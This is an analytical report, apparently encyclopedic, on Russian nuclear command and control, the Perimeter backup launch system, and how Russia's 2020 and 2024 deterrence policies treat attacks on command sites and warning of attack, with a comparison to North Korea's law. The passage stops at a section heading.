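# Russian military doctrine and official statements on automating nuclear command

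## How Russian nuclear command works

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures, command posts and communications through which a state decides to use nuclear weapons and delivers the order. Russia's system covers ballistic-missile submarines, long-range bombers and the land-based intercontinental missiles of the Strategic Missile Forces. Its most famous component, Perimeter, is a backup channel that sends launch orders by radio from rockets in flight when an attack has destroyed other links. Perimeter's Western nickname, "Dead Hand", often refers loosely to all of Russia's arrangements for retaliating after the loss of its leadership.

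Moscow has never published its nuclear command procedure. Outsiders know about it largely from Soviet veterans, among them Valery Yarynich, who wrote a book on the command system in 2003, and Gennady Khromov, who worked with the Soviet Military-Industrial Commission from the 1960s. Pavel Podvig's *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025) draws on both to reconstruct the procedure step by step. Podvig describes the Soviet system and acknowledges that today's may differ in some respects, but he expects the basic operations to be the same because the conditions that shaped them have not changed.

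### Who decides

The president is supreme commander-in-chief under Article 87.1 of the constitution, and the Law on Defence gives the supreme commander final authority over nuclear matters, as the Federation of American Scientists, a US research group, notes. The Basic Principles, the nuclear deterrence policy that Russia issued in June 2020 and replaced in November 2024, also give the president the decision to use nuclear weapons.

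The nuclear briefcase, called Cheget, is a portable terminal for following a crisis and sending coded permission to use nuclear weapons. The president has one, and by most accounts so do the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff, which runs the armed forces. The terminals are part of Kazbek, the computer-aided command network of the strategic forces. A dedicated secure line called Kavkaz connects the leaders to one another.

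Accounts differ on how many of the three nuclear briefcases are needed to authorize a launch. Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, says two. The news agency TASS says all three must confirm, according to *Что такое система «Мертвая рука» («Периметр») и как она работает*, an explainer on the Dead Hand by the Russian business outlet RBC. Podvig finds no reliable information on who must take part, though he is almost certain that the Soviet General Secretary could not order a launch alone. An older view, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control*, is that the General Staff holds the unlock and launch codes and could start an attack with or without the politicians. The law establishes who is entitled to decide, but there is little public information about whose participation the equipment physically requires.

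### From detection to the preliminary command

The sequence begins with the early-warning system. Satellites with infrared sensors look for missile launches, and radars, most of them near Russia's borders, track the missiles later in flight. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Early warning*, a status page from Podvig's research project, lists working radars at ten sites in Russia and one in Belarus. It also lists four satellites that may be in service, but reliable detection would probably require ten.

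These numbers are uncertain. Podvig had concluded that the four satellites no longer worked because they had stopped making the regular orbital corrections he expected of working satellites. In a January 2026 post on Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2026), he conceded that he might have been hasty, because other observers had noticed all four drifting west together, which looked like a planned manoeuvre, and one observer had picked up normal radio activity. Ukrainian drones appear to have damaged both radars at Armavir on 23 May 2024. The status page still lists them as operational, but an August 2026 update on Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2026) leaves open whether they have resumed work.

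Computers do much of the first assessment. The system grades its alarms as, for example, a single target, a group of targets or a massive launch. According to Ryabikhin, the software moves from one threat level to the next automatically, while the operator reports on a separate channel that a warning has gone out and may argue for blocking it as an error. The designers at first planned to give operators their own visual channel for judging the situation, but later removed it. They reasoned that leading specialists had written and tested the algorithm, whereas an operator had less training and was subject to emotion.

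The alarm then goes to the General Staff's command centre, probably after checks at one or two lower centres, although some alarms may arrive before those checks are finished. Once the General Staff has validated the alarm, the duty officer sets up a conference call with the political and military leaders. If they agree on a course of action, they use their briefcases to send what analysts call the preliminary command.

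The preliminary command allows a launch order to be transmitted later but does not itself launch anything. In peacetime the combat systems are physically incapable of carrying out a launch order, and the preliminary command connects the links they need to do so. The General Staff can probably raise the readiness of the forces on its own authority in a crisis, but it cannot issue the preliminary command without the national leadership. Podvig judges that the threshold for issuing the command is not prohibitively high, because it starts no irreversible process.

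### The launch order and its delivery

In Podvig's account, after the preliminary command the General Staff waits for confirmation of the attack, which would normally mean nuclear detonations on the country's territory. The leadership would issue a launch order only after that confirmation, and it could choose not to. Khromov told Podvig that Soviet leaders might have left a single missile, or even a single explosion, unanswered, presuming it was an accident.

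The launch order is a package of codes. One code authenticates the order, another selects the mode of operation, and the release codes unlock the weapons, according to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book edited by Podvig. The package goes down the chain of command and through many backup channels at once. Land-based missile launchers receive it directly or through their headquarters, and submarines and bombers receive it through relay stations. Ryabikhin described a newer generation of the command network that can send orders straight to individual launchers. Its first elements were due after 2016.

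Russia could retaliate with more of its nuclear forces if they had time to prepare before an attack. In a crisis, mobile missile launchers can disperse from their bases, submarines in port can put to sea, and ground crews can load nuclear weapons onto bombers, which do not carry them on peacetime patrols. A surprise attack would leave Russia with only the forces already on alert.

According to the chapter, a further safeguard was that the supreme commander could send the launch order only after the early-warning system had generated a "missile attack" signal. In a first strike there would be no incoming missiles to detect, so staff at the central command post would have to create the signal by hand, on the orders of both the supreme commander and the defence minister. This prevented the supreme commander from ordering a first strike alone.

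### Launch on warning and retaliation after ride-out

Launch on warning means launching after the early-warning system has detected an attack but before the enemy warheads land. Retaliation after ride-out means launching only after enemy warheads have exploded on one's territory. Launch on warning saves missiles that the attack would otherwise destroy, but it depends on trusting sensors. *Reducing Accidental Launch Risk*, an article in *Science & Global Security*, describes how false data from the warning system, or a misreading of true data, could cause a mistaken nuclear strike.

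The Soviet Union chose a strategy of riding out an attack before retaliating, which Podvig calls a deep second strike. A high-level commission settled on it after rival missile design bureaus promoted different strategies in the late 1960s, a dispute insiders called the "small civil war". American missiles of the 1970s were not accurate enough to destroy most Soviet silos, so a large part of the force would survive. Geography also mattered, because the Soviet Union lacked the kind of radars that the United States had far forward of its own territory. Satellites could give Soviet leaders independent confirmation of an attack, but no more time to decide.

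In the early 1980s the Soviet military began to prepare for an intermediate option, launch from under attack, in which it would launch missiles after the first explosions had confirmed the strike but while other warheads were still arriving. This required an expensive hardening programme so that missiles could leave their silos after warheads had hit neighbouring ones. The R-36M2, a heavy missile that the West calls the SS-18, received a black coating that apparently helped it fly through a mushroom cloud.

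Sources disagree on whether the Soviet command system relied on launch on warning. The Federation of American Scientists described the system as built on it, and the 2001 chapter likewise called it the main option. Khromov corrected the chapter in handwritten notes on his copy of the book, which Podvig published on Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2019). Russian writers often use *otvetno-vstrechnyi*, or "retaliatory-meeting", for launch on warning. In Khromov's strict usage, it meant a launch from under attack, which could be ordered only after the first nuclear explosions on the country's territory. He had worked on these programmes for decades, and Podvig never found a document that contradicted him. Yarynich's book also supports Khromov's point.

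Their testimony concerns the Soviet Union, and the question is open for Russia today. Dvorkin (2015), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, saw no reason to think that current strategies had discarded any of the Cold War options of first strike, launch on warning and retaliation. Podvig accepts that the command system could technically carry out a launch on warning, and that recent policy texts include warning of attack as a ground for nuclear use. But he doubts that Russia prefers this option, because its radars still cannot give its leaders enough time.

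### Reserve command posts and the three conditions

A state that plans to ride out a nuclear attack needs leaders, command posts and radio links that still work afterwards, whereas one that launches on warning needs its command system to work for some minutes before impact. Soviet planners could tolerate heavy losses of missiles. According to one document that Podvig cites, only about 15 percent of mobile launchers were expected to survive, but these were expected to be enough to destroy 80 targets in the United States. Losing the ability to order a launch was more serious, because in such a centralised system a decapitation strike (an attack that kills a country's leaders or cuts their communications before they can order retaliation) might have left the surviving missiles with no instructions.

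Russia therefore has reserve command posts. Some are aircraft, and the 2001 chapter also mentions posts on trains, a hardened station in the Moscow region and a deep, then-unfinished bunker under Yamantau Mountain in the southern Urals. Another post, Object 1335, is inside Kosvinsky Kamen mountain.

A reserve post can issue a launch order without hearing from the president, but only on conditions. The usual account gives three:

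- The supreme commander has authorized this form of retaliation in advance, most probably together with the preliminary command.
- The post has lost contact with the leadership. In Podvig's version it must also establish the loss of the General Staff's central command post.
- Sensors, including seismic detectors, have confirmed nuclear explosions on national territory.

Once all three conditions are met, the officers at the post can launch using their own authorizing codes. It is unknown whether they may use their own judgment and decide not to launch. The conditions limit the effect of a false alarm, because a faulty satellite could produce a warning but would not produce explosions. This protection is weaker once the leadership has given its authorization, because the only remaining safeguards are the instruments and the people reading them.

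### Perimeter

By the early 1970s Soviet commanders feared that enemy jamming would cut the links of the Strategic Missile Forces, which would keep a reserve post's order from reaching the missiles. A government decree of 30 August 1974 assigned the Yuzhnoye design bureau, in what is now Ukraine, to build a way to get orders through despite jamming. The reference site missilery.info, which draws on the bureau's published history, describes the resulting system.

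The command missile, a rocket with a transmitter in place of a warhead, was the central part of the system. The engineers adapted an existing intercontinental missile, the MR UR-100 UTTKh, and fitted a head section that held a steady orientation in flight so that its signal would reach the ground. A special command post launched these rockets by remote control, on orders from higher command. To receive the signal, crews fitted new antennas and radio sets to the missile launchers and command posts of the Strategic Missile Forces.

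The first command missile flew on 26 December 1979, on a path planned to reach an altitude of about 4,000 kilometres and a range of about 4,500 kilometres. The state commission had set aside ten missiles for the trials and was satisfied after seven launches. During the programme, command missiles in flight triggered real launches of other missiles. RBC recounts a 1984 exercise in which a command missile from the Polotsk area, in Belarus, triggered the launch of a heavy missile at Baikonur, in Kazakhstan, whose warhead landed on the Kura test range in Kamchatka.

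Perimeter's flight trials ended in March 1982. During the trials, the government ordered the system extended to submarines and aircraft. Perimeter went on duty in January 1985, though Ryabikhin, citing the Defence Ministry's website, gives 1986. The original missiles came off duty in June 1995 under the START I arms-reduction treaty. According to the 2001 chapter, a version with modified RT-2PM missiles (known in the West as the SS-25) had taken over by then.

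A command missile would broadcast the launch order and the codes for 20 to 50 minutes while in flight. Silo missiles that received the signal could launch without any action by their crews, even if every other connection had failed. Perimeter is only one of many channels, and Podvig (2026), in *Is the Dead Hand back?*, calls the common use of the name for the entire system of retaliation "not quite correct".

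### Data, channels and decisions

Popular accounts of a Russian doomsday machine confuse three jobs that equipment can do: processing data, delivering orders and deciding to launch. Early-warning software processes data when it turns satellite and radar readings into an alarm with a threat level. A command missile delivers an order when it broadcasts codes and a silo missile responds with nobody at the console. A machine that decides would turn sensor readings into a launch order with no person able to refuse.

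According to an RBC explainer citing the news agency RIA Novosti, Perimeter detects signs of a nuclear attack, then queries the General Staff and then Kazbek. If nobody answers, its software makes the decision to strike. RBC acknowledges in the same explainer that Russia has not disclosed its procedure for ordering a nuclear strike. Ryabikhin mentions unconfirmed reports of artificial intelligence software at Perimeter's core, but adds that the system's characteristics are unknown. Soviet designers proposed fully automatic retaliation, but by all indications the leadership never adopted it.

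Russian has separate words for automated and automatic systems, though writers do not always distinguish between them. In an *automated* (*avtomatizirovannyi*) system, machines assist people, who remain part of its operation. An *automatic* (*avtomaticheskii*) system acts without a further human decision once someone has switched it on.

Podvig thinks that whether an officer or a circuit triggers the launch at a reserve post deep in a mountain matters less than people suppose. If the rule is to launch when certain conditions hold, he sees little difference between an officer turning a key on seeing a red light and the light's signal going straight to the circuit. He worries more about the earlier steps of assessing warning data and issuing the preliminary command, where computers already do part of the work and human judgement has most to contribute.

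Two Soviet incidents offer some evidence that officers do exercise judgment. In September 1983 the satellite warning system's software reported several American missiles and automatically passed the alarm up the chain of command. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, found no visual confirmation and reported the alarm as false. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent an order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centres of the Strategic Missile Forces, and all but one recognized the error. Neither case came near a launch, and in both the officers had reason to distrust their equipment. Operators might question a more reliable system less, and an officer who confirms whatever the screen shows adds little by being there.

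Public evidence on how far Russia has automated these steps, or intends to, comes from policy texts, testimony by officers and developers, construction records from a command post, threats by politicians, articles in military journals, and diplomatic documents.

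## What Russian nuclear policy says about attacks on command systems

One clause in the Basic Principles deals with attacks on the sites Russia would need in order to retaliate. This clause is the main public statement of how Moscow would treat an attack on its nuclear command and control.

### The status and purpose of the Basic Principles

Russia kept its nuclear deterrence policy secret until 2020. Boris Yeltsin signed a decree on nuclear doctrine in November 1993, but the government never published the document, according to TASS's *FACTBOX*, a short history of the policy. The public military doctrines of 2000, 2010 and 2014, which cover defence as a whole, contain only a few lines on nuclear use. In comments collected by the Russian International Affairs Council (2020), the Russian expert Alexander Yermakov said he had expected a new edition of the deterrence policy that year, because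 the previous one dated from 2010, and that the important news was its publication.

President Vladimir Putin approved that first public edition on 2 June 2020, by Decree No. 355. Bugos (2020), in *Russia Releases Nuclear Deterrence Policy*, notes that Russia had never before released a consolidated deterrence policy. Decree No. 991, signed on 19 November 2024, revoked the 2020 decree and put the current edition into effect that day, according to a Kremlin statement that IEU Monitoring (2024) reposted.

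The Basic Principles are a "strategic planning document", a category created by a 2014 federal law (No. 172-FZ). They bind every state body and organization involved in nuclear deterrence. They do not commit the president to any particular response, and he can replace them by decree, as he did in 2024. They also rank below the 2014 military doctrine, as Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov has indicated. In a comparison of the two editions on the website of Harvard's Belfer Center, Simon Saradzhyan pointed out that the doctrine would therefore need updating, since it still had the older, narrower conditions for nuclear use.

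The Basic Principles are a declaratory text, meaning a public statement, intended to influence opponents, of when a state might use nuclear weapons. Johnson, in *Russia's Deceptive Nuclear Policy*, assumes that Russia also has secret guidance for actual operations and finds it unbelievable that Moscow would publish it. Sokov (2020), in *Russia Clarifies Its Nuclear Deterrence Policy*, argues that clear conditions strengthen deterrence, because an opponent facing vague ones may wrongly conclude that some action will go unanswered. But being too clear also has a drawback. Andrey Baklitskiy, another Russian expert, observed that states do not want to give permission for everything below the line they draw.

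The 2024 edition appeared on the day Ukraine fired American ATACMS missiles at Russia's Bryansk region. Podvig thought the changes had been in preparation for some time, but that Moscow had chosen the date to show its disapproval of Washington's permission for such strikes.

The Basic Principles may have limited influence on a real decision to use nuclear weapons. Saradzhyan notes that Russian war games had apparently rehearsed nuclear use against threats to territorial integrity years before that condition entered the policy. Putin also reportedly considered using nuclear weapons during Ukraine's counteroffensive in late 2022, a situation that neither the 2020 text nor the 2014 doctrine covered. Alexey Stepanov, of the Russian Academy of Sciences, expected leaders in a real crisis to act on the data in front of them rather than on doctrinal documents. The Basic Principles are therefore better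 evidence of which attacks Moscow wants to deter than of what its forces would do, and even weaker evidence of what equipment those forces use.

### The infrastructure clause

Paragraph 19 of both the 2020 and 2024 editions lists conditions that "determine the possibility" of nuclear use. The 2020 edition had four conditions and the 2024 edition has five, including warning of certain kinds of attack. The Russian newspaper Kommersant (2024) reported that two conditions had not changed, one of them the condition on critical infrastructure, item (c) in English translations. The wording of that clause is identical in the two Russian texts.

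English translations give a different impression. The table compares each element of the clause in two translations, *Foundations of State Policy of the Russian Federation* (2020) by CNA, a US research organization, and *Fundamentals of the State Policy of the Russian Federation* (2024) by the Russia Maritime Studies Institute at the US Naval War College.

| Element | Russian wording (same in 2020 and 2024) | CNA, from the 2020 text | Russia Maritime Studies Institute, from the 2024 text |
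|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of action | воздействие противника на | adversary actions affecting | a strike by an adversary on |
| Targets | критически важные государственные или военные объекты Российской Федерации | critically important state or military objects of the Russian Federation | vital governmental or military sites of the Russian Federation |
| Test | вывод из строя которых приведет к срыву ответных действий ядерных сил | the disablement of which could lead to the disruption of retaliatory actions by nuclear forces | the disruption of which would undermine its nuclear forces' response actions |

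The English versions of the clause differ only because of translation. A reader who has only those versions might think that Moscow had narrowed the clause from any harmful action to a strike. The Russian word, *vozdeistvie*, means an action upon something or an effect on it, and is broader than a strike (*udar*) or an attack (*napadenie*). The drafters used both of those narrower words elsewhere in the Basic Principles.

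Experts have disagreed about what the clause covers. Sokov took it to mean American precision-guided conventional weapons destroying Russian missile launchers and command centres, which he considered far-fetched. Yermakov also thought it covered conventional attacks on nuclear command and communications, but he believed the development of non-nuclear hypersonic weapons made it necessary to say so. Vitaly Kabernik, of the Moscow university MGIMO, saw it as a response to sabotage, including operations in cyberspace. Natalia Romashkina, of the Moscow research institute IMEMO, also thought it addressed cyberattack. The Russian noun is broad enough to allow all of these readings. Stepanov complained that he could not tell what kind of attack the drafters meant, or how Russia would establish who was responsible.

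The clause also covers a wide range of targets. "State or military" sites could include the General Staff's command centre, a reserve command post, a communications hub or an early-warning radar, and perhaps civilian networks that carry military traffic. Moscow has not published a list. The clause does not specify whether "nuclear forces" means only the strategic forces or includes shorter-range weapons, another gap that Stepanov noticed.

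The clause covers only sites whose disabling will lead to the *sryv*, the breakdown or derailing, of the nuclear forces' response. The Russian verb is a plain future, "will lead", so CNA's "could lead" sets a lower threshold than the original. The condition depends on the importance of the site, not the outcome of the attack. Read literally, an unsuccessful attack on a sufficiently important command post would meet it, whereas the complete destruction of a less important one would not.

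Under the wording of paragraph 19, meeting the condition makes nuclear use possible but does not oblige Russia to do anything. Sokov, however, described the paragraph as a list of cases in which Russia would almost definitely use nuclear weapons.

### Earlier doctrines and the American parallel

The concern behind the clause predates the Basic Principles. The 2010 military doctrine listed obstruction of state and military command systems among the main military threats to Russia, along with disruption of the strategic nuclear forces, the missile-warning system and the monitoring of space. The 2014 doctrine repeated the item. In these documents, a "threat" is more serious than a "danger" because it implies a real possibility of armed conflict.

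Neither doctrine made such disruption a ground for nuclear use, which both reserved for responding to weapons of mass destruction or to conventional aggression that threatened the state's existence. The 2000 doctrine was looser and allowed nuclear use against large-scale conventional aggression in "situations critical to the national security" of Russia, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia's Military Doctrine*. In 2020 Moscow moved interference with command and warning systems from its list of threats to its list of conditions for nuclear use, at least where the interference would disrupt retaliation.

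The United States had made a similar statement two years earlier, in the Defense Department's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review. The review allowed for nuclear use in "extreme circumstances", which could include significant non-nuclear strategic attacks, such as those on American or allied nuclear forces, their command and control, or their warning and attack assessment systems. Konstantin Bogdanov, also of IMEMO, saw the Basic Principles as partly a conceptual response to the review, and warned that the mirroring itself lowered the threshold for nuclear use.

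The American influence is plausible, though the 2010 doctrine shows that Moscow's underlying concern did not come from Washington. The American text lists types of system, which clearly include warning radars, and extends to allies. The Russian text covers only Russia's own sites and leaves Moscow to judge which of them retaliation depends on, so an opponent cannot easily tell whether Russian planners consider a particular radar indispensable.

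### Cyberattacks, radar strikes and jamming

A cyberattack easily fits the Russian description of the action, since *vozdeistvie* is also a common word in Russian military writing for hostile action through information systems. If the attack stopped the General Staff from sending a launch order, there would be a strong case that it also met the test, but stealing data from the network used to send the order would not meet it. Dormant malicious software in a command network would be a harder case, because whoever found it might not know who the intruder was or whether the intruder meant to spy or to disable the network.

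When a conventional strike hits an early-warning radar, the action and the target are clear, but it is harder to judge whether the loss would undermine Russia's nuclear response. Losing one radar opens a gap in one sector of a network with sites at eleven locations. How much that matters depends on whether Russia plans to launch on warning or to retaliate after riding out an attack, which is unresolved. Under launch on warning, a blind sector could delay the order until missiles had landed. Under ride-out, the response depends much more on command posts and communications that survive the attack, so losing a radar would not by itself prevent it. A simultaneous attack on many radars would be more serious under either strategy, because Moscow would probably take it for the start of a nuclear attack.

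Jamming a satellite could count as an action affecting a Russian "object", because the Russian word also covers things in space and the clause does not require permanent damage. But Russia has at most four early-warning satellites in service, too few for reliable detection, so its retaliation can hardly depend on any one of them. Jamming a communications satellite would matter more if the satellite carried launch orders, although Russia sends those through many channels at once. The 2024 edition added an adversary's anti-satellite weapons to its list of military dangers that Russia wants nuclear weapons to deter, but being on that list does not make a danger a condition for nuclear use.

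Backup systems complicate all three cases because the more ways Russia has to transmit an order, the fewer sites there are whose loss would undermine its response. Perimeter therefore makes the test harder to meet, if Russian leaders trust it to work.

### The strikes on radars and bomber bases

Ukraine has attacked sites of the kind that the clause seems to protect. A few days after the drone strike on the Armavir radars on 23 May 2024, a Ukrainian drone targeted another early-warning radar near Orsk, close to the border with Kazakhstan, with unclear results. An unnamed American official told the *Washington Post* that the United States had raised its concerns about the attacks with Kyiv.

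Dmitry Rogozin, a Russian senator and former head of the space agency, blamed the United States for the Armavir strike and warned of a collapse of strategic security between the nuclear powers. Putin was calmer, saying at the St Petersburg economic forum on 7 June that Russia could use nuclear weapons in the exceptional case of a threat to its sovereignty and territorial integrity, but that he did not think such a case had arisen. He did not rule out changing the policy.

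When that change came in November, Moscow broadened several of the conditions for nuclear use but left the infrastructure clause unchanged. Officials may have thought the clause already covered attacks on radars, or they may have concluded that the damage at Armavir fell well short of its threshold and seen no reason to lower it. The published text is compatible with both explanations.

On 1 June 2025, in an operation called Spider's Web, Ukraine's security service launched drones from trucks inside Russia at long-range bomber bases, some of them thousands of kilometres from the front. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials told Reuters that about 20 were hit and about ten of those destroyed. Russia's Defence Ministry acknowledged that aircraft had caught fire at bases in the Murmansk and Irkutsk regions, and called the operation a terrorist attack. After a telephone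 call with Putin on 4 June, President Donald Trump said Putin had told him that Russia would have to respond. Two days later Russia launched a large attack on Ukraine with conventional missiles and drones, and the ministry presented it as the response.

These events count against the broadest reading of the clause. Baklitskiy took the 2020 text to mean that *any* conventional aggression against Russia's nuclear forces could bring a nuclear response. The bomber bases housed part of those forces, but Russia could still retaliate because the attack left its submarines and land-based missiles untouched, and its bombers do not carry nuclear weapons on peacetime patrols anyway. Neither the loss of some bombers nor the damage to one radar station would therefore meet the test as worded.

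The fact that Russia did not use nuclear weapons does not confirm that Moscow reasoned in this way. Putin may have judged that the condition was met but decided against using them because of the likely consequences, or because conventional weapons served him well enough. By June 2025 the Basic Principles also treated aggression by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's support as a joint attack, which gave him more possible justifications for using them. The two episodes show that damage to a nuclear-related site does not always lead to nuclear use. They do not show how Russia would respond to an attack on a central command post, or to the loss of several radars during a crisis with the United States.

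### The president's decision and centralized control

Both editions assign the decision on nuclear use to the president in a single sentence (paragraph 18 in 2020 and paragraph 20 in 2024). The sections that follow give other bodies supporting tasks. For example, the Defence Ministry plans and carries out military measures through the General Staff.

The sentence on the president contains no exceptions and no procedure. Neither edition addresses the president's death or loss of contact, a successor, or authority given in advance to a reserve command post. If a president authorized retaliation beforehand and officers in a bunker later launched the missiles, Moscow could still maintain that the president had made the decision. It could even say this if he had ordered his officers to switch on a machine that then launched them. The sentence establishes who holds the authority but does not commit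 Russia to having a person make the final choice at the moment of launch.

A principle added in 2024 calls for centralized control over the use of nuclear weapons, "including those located outside the territory of the Russian Federation". The 2020 edition had required only centralized state control over the agencies involved in deterrence. The obvious reason for the addition is Belarus, where President Alexander Lukashenko said in April 2024 that Russia had placed several dozen nuclear warheads, according to TASS. The new principle keeps control over their use with Moscow. It concerns how authority is divided between governments and commanders, and has no evident bearing on automation.

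The Basic Principles do not address automation. The full Russian texts of 2020 and 2024 do not contain the words "automated" or "automatic", mention artificial intelligence, or name Perimeter. The only unmanned machines they mention are a potential adversary's drones.

Kabernik nevertheless found support for automated retaliation in the 2020 text. He argued that the paragraph requiring deterrence to make an adversary understand that retaliation is inevitable legitimized the development of various "Dead Hand" systems. The same paragraph survives in the 2024 edition, which also requires forces able to inflict unacceptable damage "in any circumstance". An automatic launch system would serve those aims, but so would submarines on patrol, mobile missiles or a well-protected, staffed command post. Automation would therefore be compatible with the policy, but Kabernik gave no evidence that the drafters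 had it in mind. Sokov thought in 2020 that further automation of the launch decision was "not out of the question", but he based this on the short flight times of hypersonic missiles rather than on the text.

### North Korea's automatic strike

Under North Korea's nuclear forces law of September 2022, if an attack endangers the command and control system of those forces, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately". *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through*, a Reuters report republished by the Business Standard, quotes the passage from the North Korean state news agency. According to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*, Pyongyang had never stated this before. The strike is to follow an operation plan decided in advance.

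Russia's policy and North Korea's law both address attacks on nuclear command systems. Russia's policy allows nuclear use in response to such an attack but leaves the decision to the president. North Korea's law orders a nuclear strike even if an attack only endangers the command system.

Even so, the law does not describe a machine. *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022), an analysis from the US-based North Korea publication 38 North, acknowledged the resemblance to Perimeter but noted that the law also provides for a command organization of officials, appointed by Kim Jong Un, to assist him from the decision through to its execution. The analysis concluded that "automatically" most likely meant that officers would transmit and carry out an order prepared in advance, with little or no discretion.

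In May 2026, Fox News' *North Korea updates constitution to require automatic nuclear strike* presented the automatic-strike provision as a new constitutional requirement, although its wording is almost the same as that of the 2022 law. The comparison of texts in Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* shows that Article 89 of the revised constitution instead gives Kim command of the nuclear forces and allows him to delegate the authority to use them. South Korea's government had released the document that month. North Korea put the amended constitution online on 11 November, according to Cole's *North Korea drops new constitution* (2026).

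Delegation lets another person decide whether to launch, while an automatic strike requires no decision. According to 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026), Article 89 very probably just publicizes existing plans, and the delegated authority dates back to the 2022 law. An earlier 38 North analysis had found nothing in that law to suggest that launch authority would pass to anyone else. Specialists thus disagree about who would act after Kim's death even though North Korea's law is public, and Russia has published no comparable provision.

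## Warning of attack as a ground for nuclear use in the 2024 policy

Two of the five conditions for nuclear use in paragraph 19 of the Basic Principles rely on sensor data and apply before an attack has done any damage. Item (a), on ballistic missiles, dates from 2020. Item (e), on aircraft, cruise missiles, drones and hypersonic weapons, is new in the 2024 edition. Unlike the infrastructure clause, which depends on how important a site is to retaliation, these two depend on how far Russia's leaders trust a warning and how quickly they would have to act on it.

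### The wording of the two clauses

The table breaks both clauses into their parts, using the Russia Maritime Studies Institute's translation of the 2024 text and the Russian original.

| Element | Item (a), ballistic missiles | Item (e), other aerospace weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | "the receipt of reliable information" (поступление достоверной информации) | the same words |
| Event | "the launch" (о старте) | "the massive launch (take-off)" (о массированном старте (взлете)) |
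| Weapons | "ballistic missiles" (баллистических ракет) | "aerospace strike capabilities" (средств воздушно-космического нападения): strategic and tactical aircraft, cruise missiles, and unmanned, hypersonic and other craft |
| Place | "attacking the territories of the Russian Federation and/or its allies" (атакующих территории Российской Федерации и (или) ее союзников) | "crossing of the state border of the Russian Federation" (пересечении ими государственной границы Российской Федерации) |

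The ballistic missile clause sets no minimum number or range of missiles, and it extends to Russia's allies. The 2024 clause is narrower because it requires a massed launch and the weapons must cross Russia's own border. A wave of cruise missiles against Belarus would therefore have to qualify under another condition. But the 2024 clause covers many more kinds of weapon, most of which usually carry conventional warheads.

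Neither clause requires the incoming weapons to be nuclear, and a radar or satellite could not establish whether they were. Dmitri Trenin of Moscow's Higher School of Economics, in his contribution to a collection of expert comments by Krivolapov and colleagues, interpreted the new condition as applying regardless of the weapons' capabilities.

Putin announced the new condition on 25 September 2024 at the Security Council's standing conference on nuclear deterrence. TASS reported that the conference normally meets in private and had not met for more than a year, but this time the Kremlin made his opening address public. He presented the changes as the recommendations of specialists from several ministries after a year of analysis (Liang and Mutalov, 2024, *Putin Previews Changes To Nuclear Policy*). He spoke of "a massive launch of air and space attack weapons" that crossed the border, and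 listed the same types of weapon as the November decree, which kept the condition almost unchanged.

Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, described the changes as a signal to the West about the consequences of an attack on Russia, according to The Insider's *Putin's press secretary*. Officials therefore wrote the clause at least partly for foreign readers.

### Reliable, massed and across the border

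The Russian adjective *dostovernyi* means trustworthy or authentic. The Basic Principles set no technical standard for it and do not specify which sensors must agree or who certifies the result. In practice, the warning system's command centres would make the judgement first, then the General Staff, and finally the leaders on the conference call.

A strict standard for ballistic missiles would require a satellite and a radar to detect the same attack independently, known as dual phenomenology. Russia planned to have the satellites for this. In December 2019, *Russia Launching New Missile Warning Satellites* (Dahlgren, 2019) reported that three of the new Kupol satellites were in orbit and that Moscow intended to launch nine by 2022. At most four are in service now, so the General Staff might often have only radar data.

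A warning system with good sensors can still produce false data. Podvig recounts that on 13 January 1978, a senior Communist Party official was visiting a warning radar in the Soviet Far East. To demonstrate the equipment, the unit's commander ran the combat computer in training mode without telling his superiors. The computer generated a simulated missile attack from China, and the alarm reached every higher command centre, including the General Staff's. The warning army's command centre cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the projected impact. The radar and computer were both working properly, and the staff had to work out where the data came from.

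The 2024 clause depends largely on detection outside the early-warning system. Air-defence radars, patrol aircraft and observers on the ground have to find cruise missiles and drones flying at low altitude. A low-flying weapon can stay below a radar's horizon until it is close, and a radar operator may not be able to tell a cheap decoy from an armed drone.

No official text gives a number for "massed". Oleg Krivolapov, of the Russian Academy of Sciences, wrote in the same collection of comments that the leadership would decide according to circumstances what counted as massive and which targets might justify a nuclear response. The early-warning system has an alarm level called "a massive launch", but it applies to ballistic missiles, and the policy's clause on ballistic missiles does not use the word "massed". Moscow may have set an equivalent level for drones and aircraft, but it has not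 published one. Software could classify a raid as massed only if someone gave it a threshold, and the policy leaves that threshold to political judgement.

Crossing the border seems the most objective of the three terms, since air-defence crews can log the time and place. Bombers taking off together from bases in Poland would not meet this condition until they entered Russian airspace. But the border's location is disputed, because Russia claims Crimea and four other Ukrainian provinces as its own territory. Grajewski (2024), in *Russia's Updated Nuclear Doctrine Isn't a Blueprint for Weapons Use*, points out that the policy does not explicitly address whether its conditions apply to the four provinces annexed in 2022. If they do, Ukrainian aircraft and drones cross Russia's "state border" whenever they fly over some of the land Ukraine is defending.

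Some of the vagueness in the Basic Principles is deliberate. One of the document's principles of deterrence is to keep an adversary uncertain about the scale, time and place of nuclear use.

### Permission without an order

Like the infrastructure clause, the two warning clauses permit nuclear use without ordering it, and the decision remains the president's. Other passages also suggest that someone would deliberate before nuclear weapons were used. Paragraph 5 calls nuclear use a last resort and a forced measure. Under paragraph 21, the president may, if necessary, tell other governments that Russia is ready to use nuclear weapons or has decided to do so. Such a notice would make little sense if receiving the warning data amounted to a decision to use them.

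Paragraph 18 reserves the right to use nuclear weapons in response to weapons of mass destruction, or to conventional aggression that critically threatens the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus. The two warning clauses in paragraph 19 do not repeat this test, and the policy does not explain how the paragraphs relate. On a narrow reading, warning data matters only as early evidence of an attack that paragraph 18 covers, so a large raid that threatens little would not qualify. On a broad reading, each item in paragraph 19 is enough by itself. Trenin took the broad view when he called a massed aerospace attack sufficient for a nuclear strike.

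### How much time each weapon leaves

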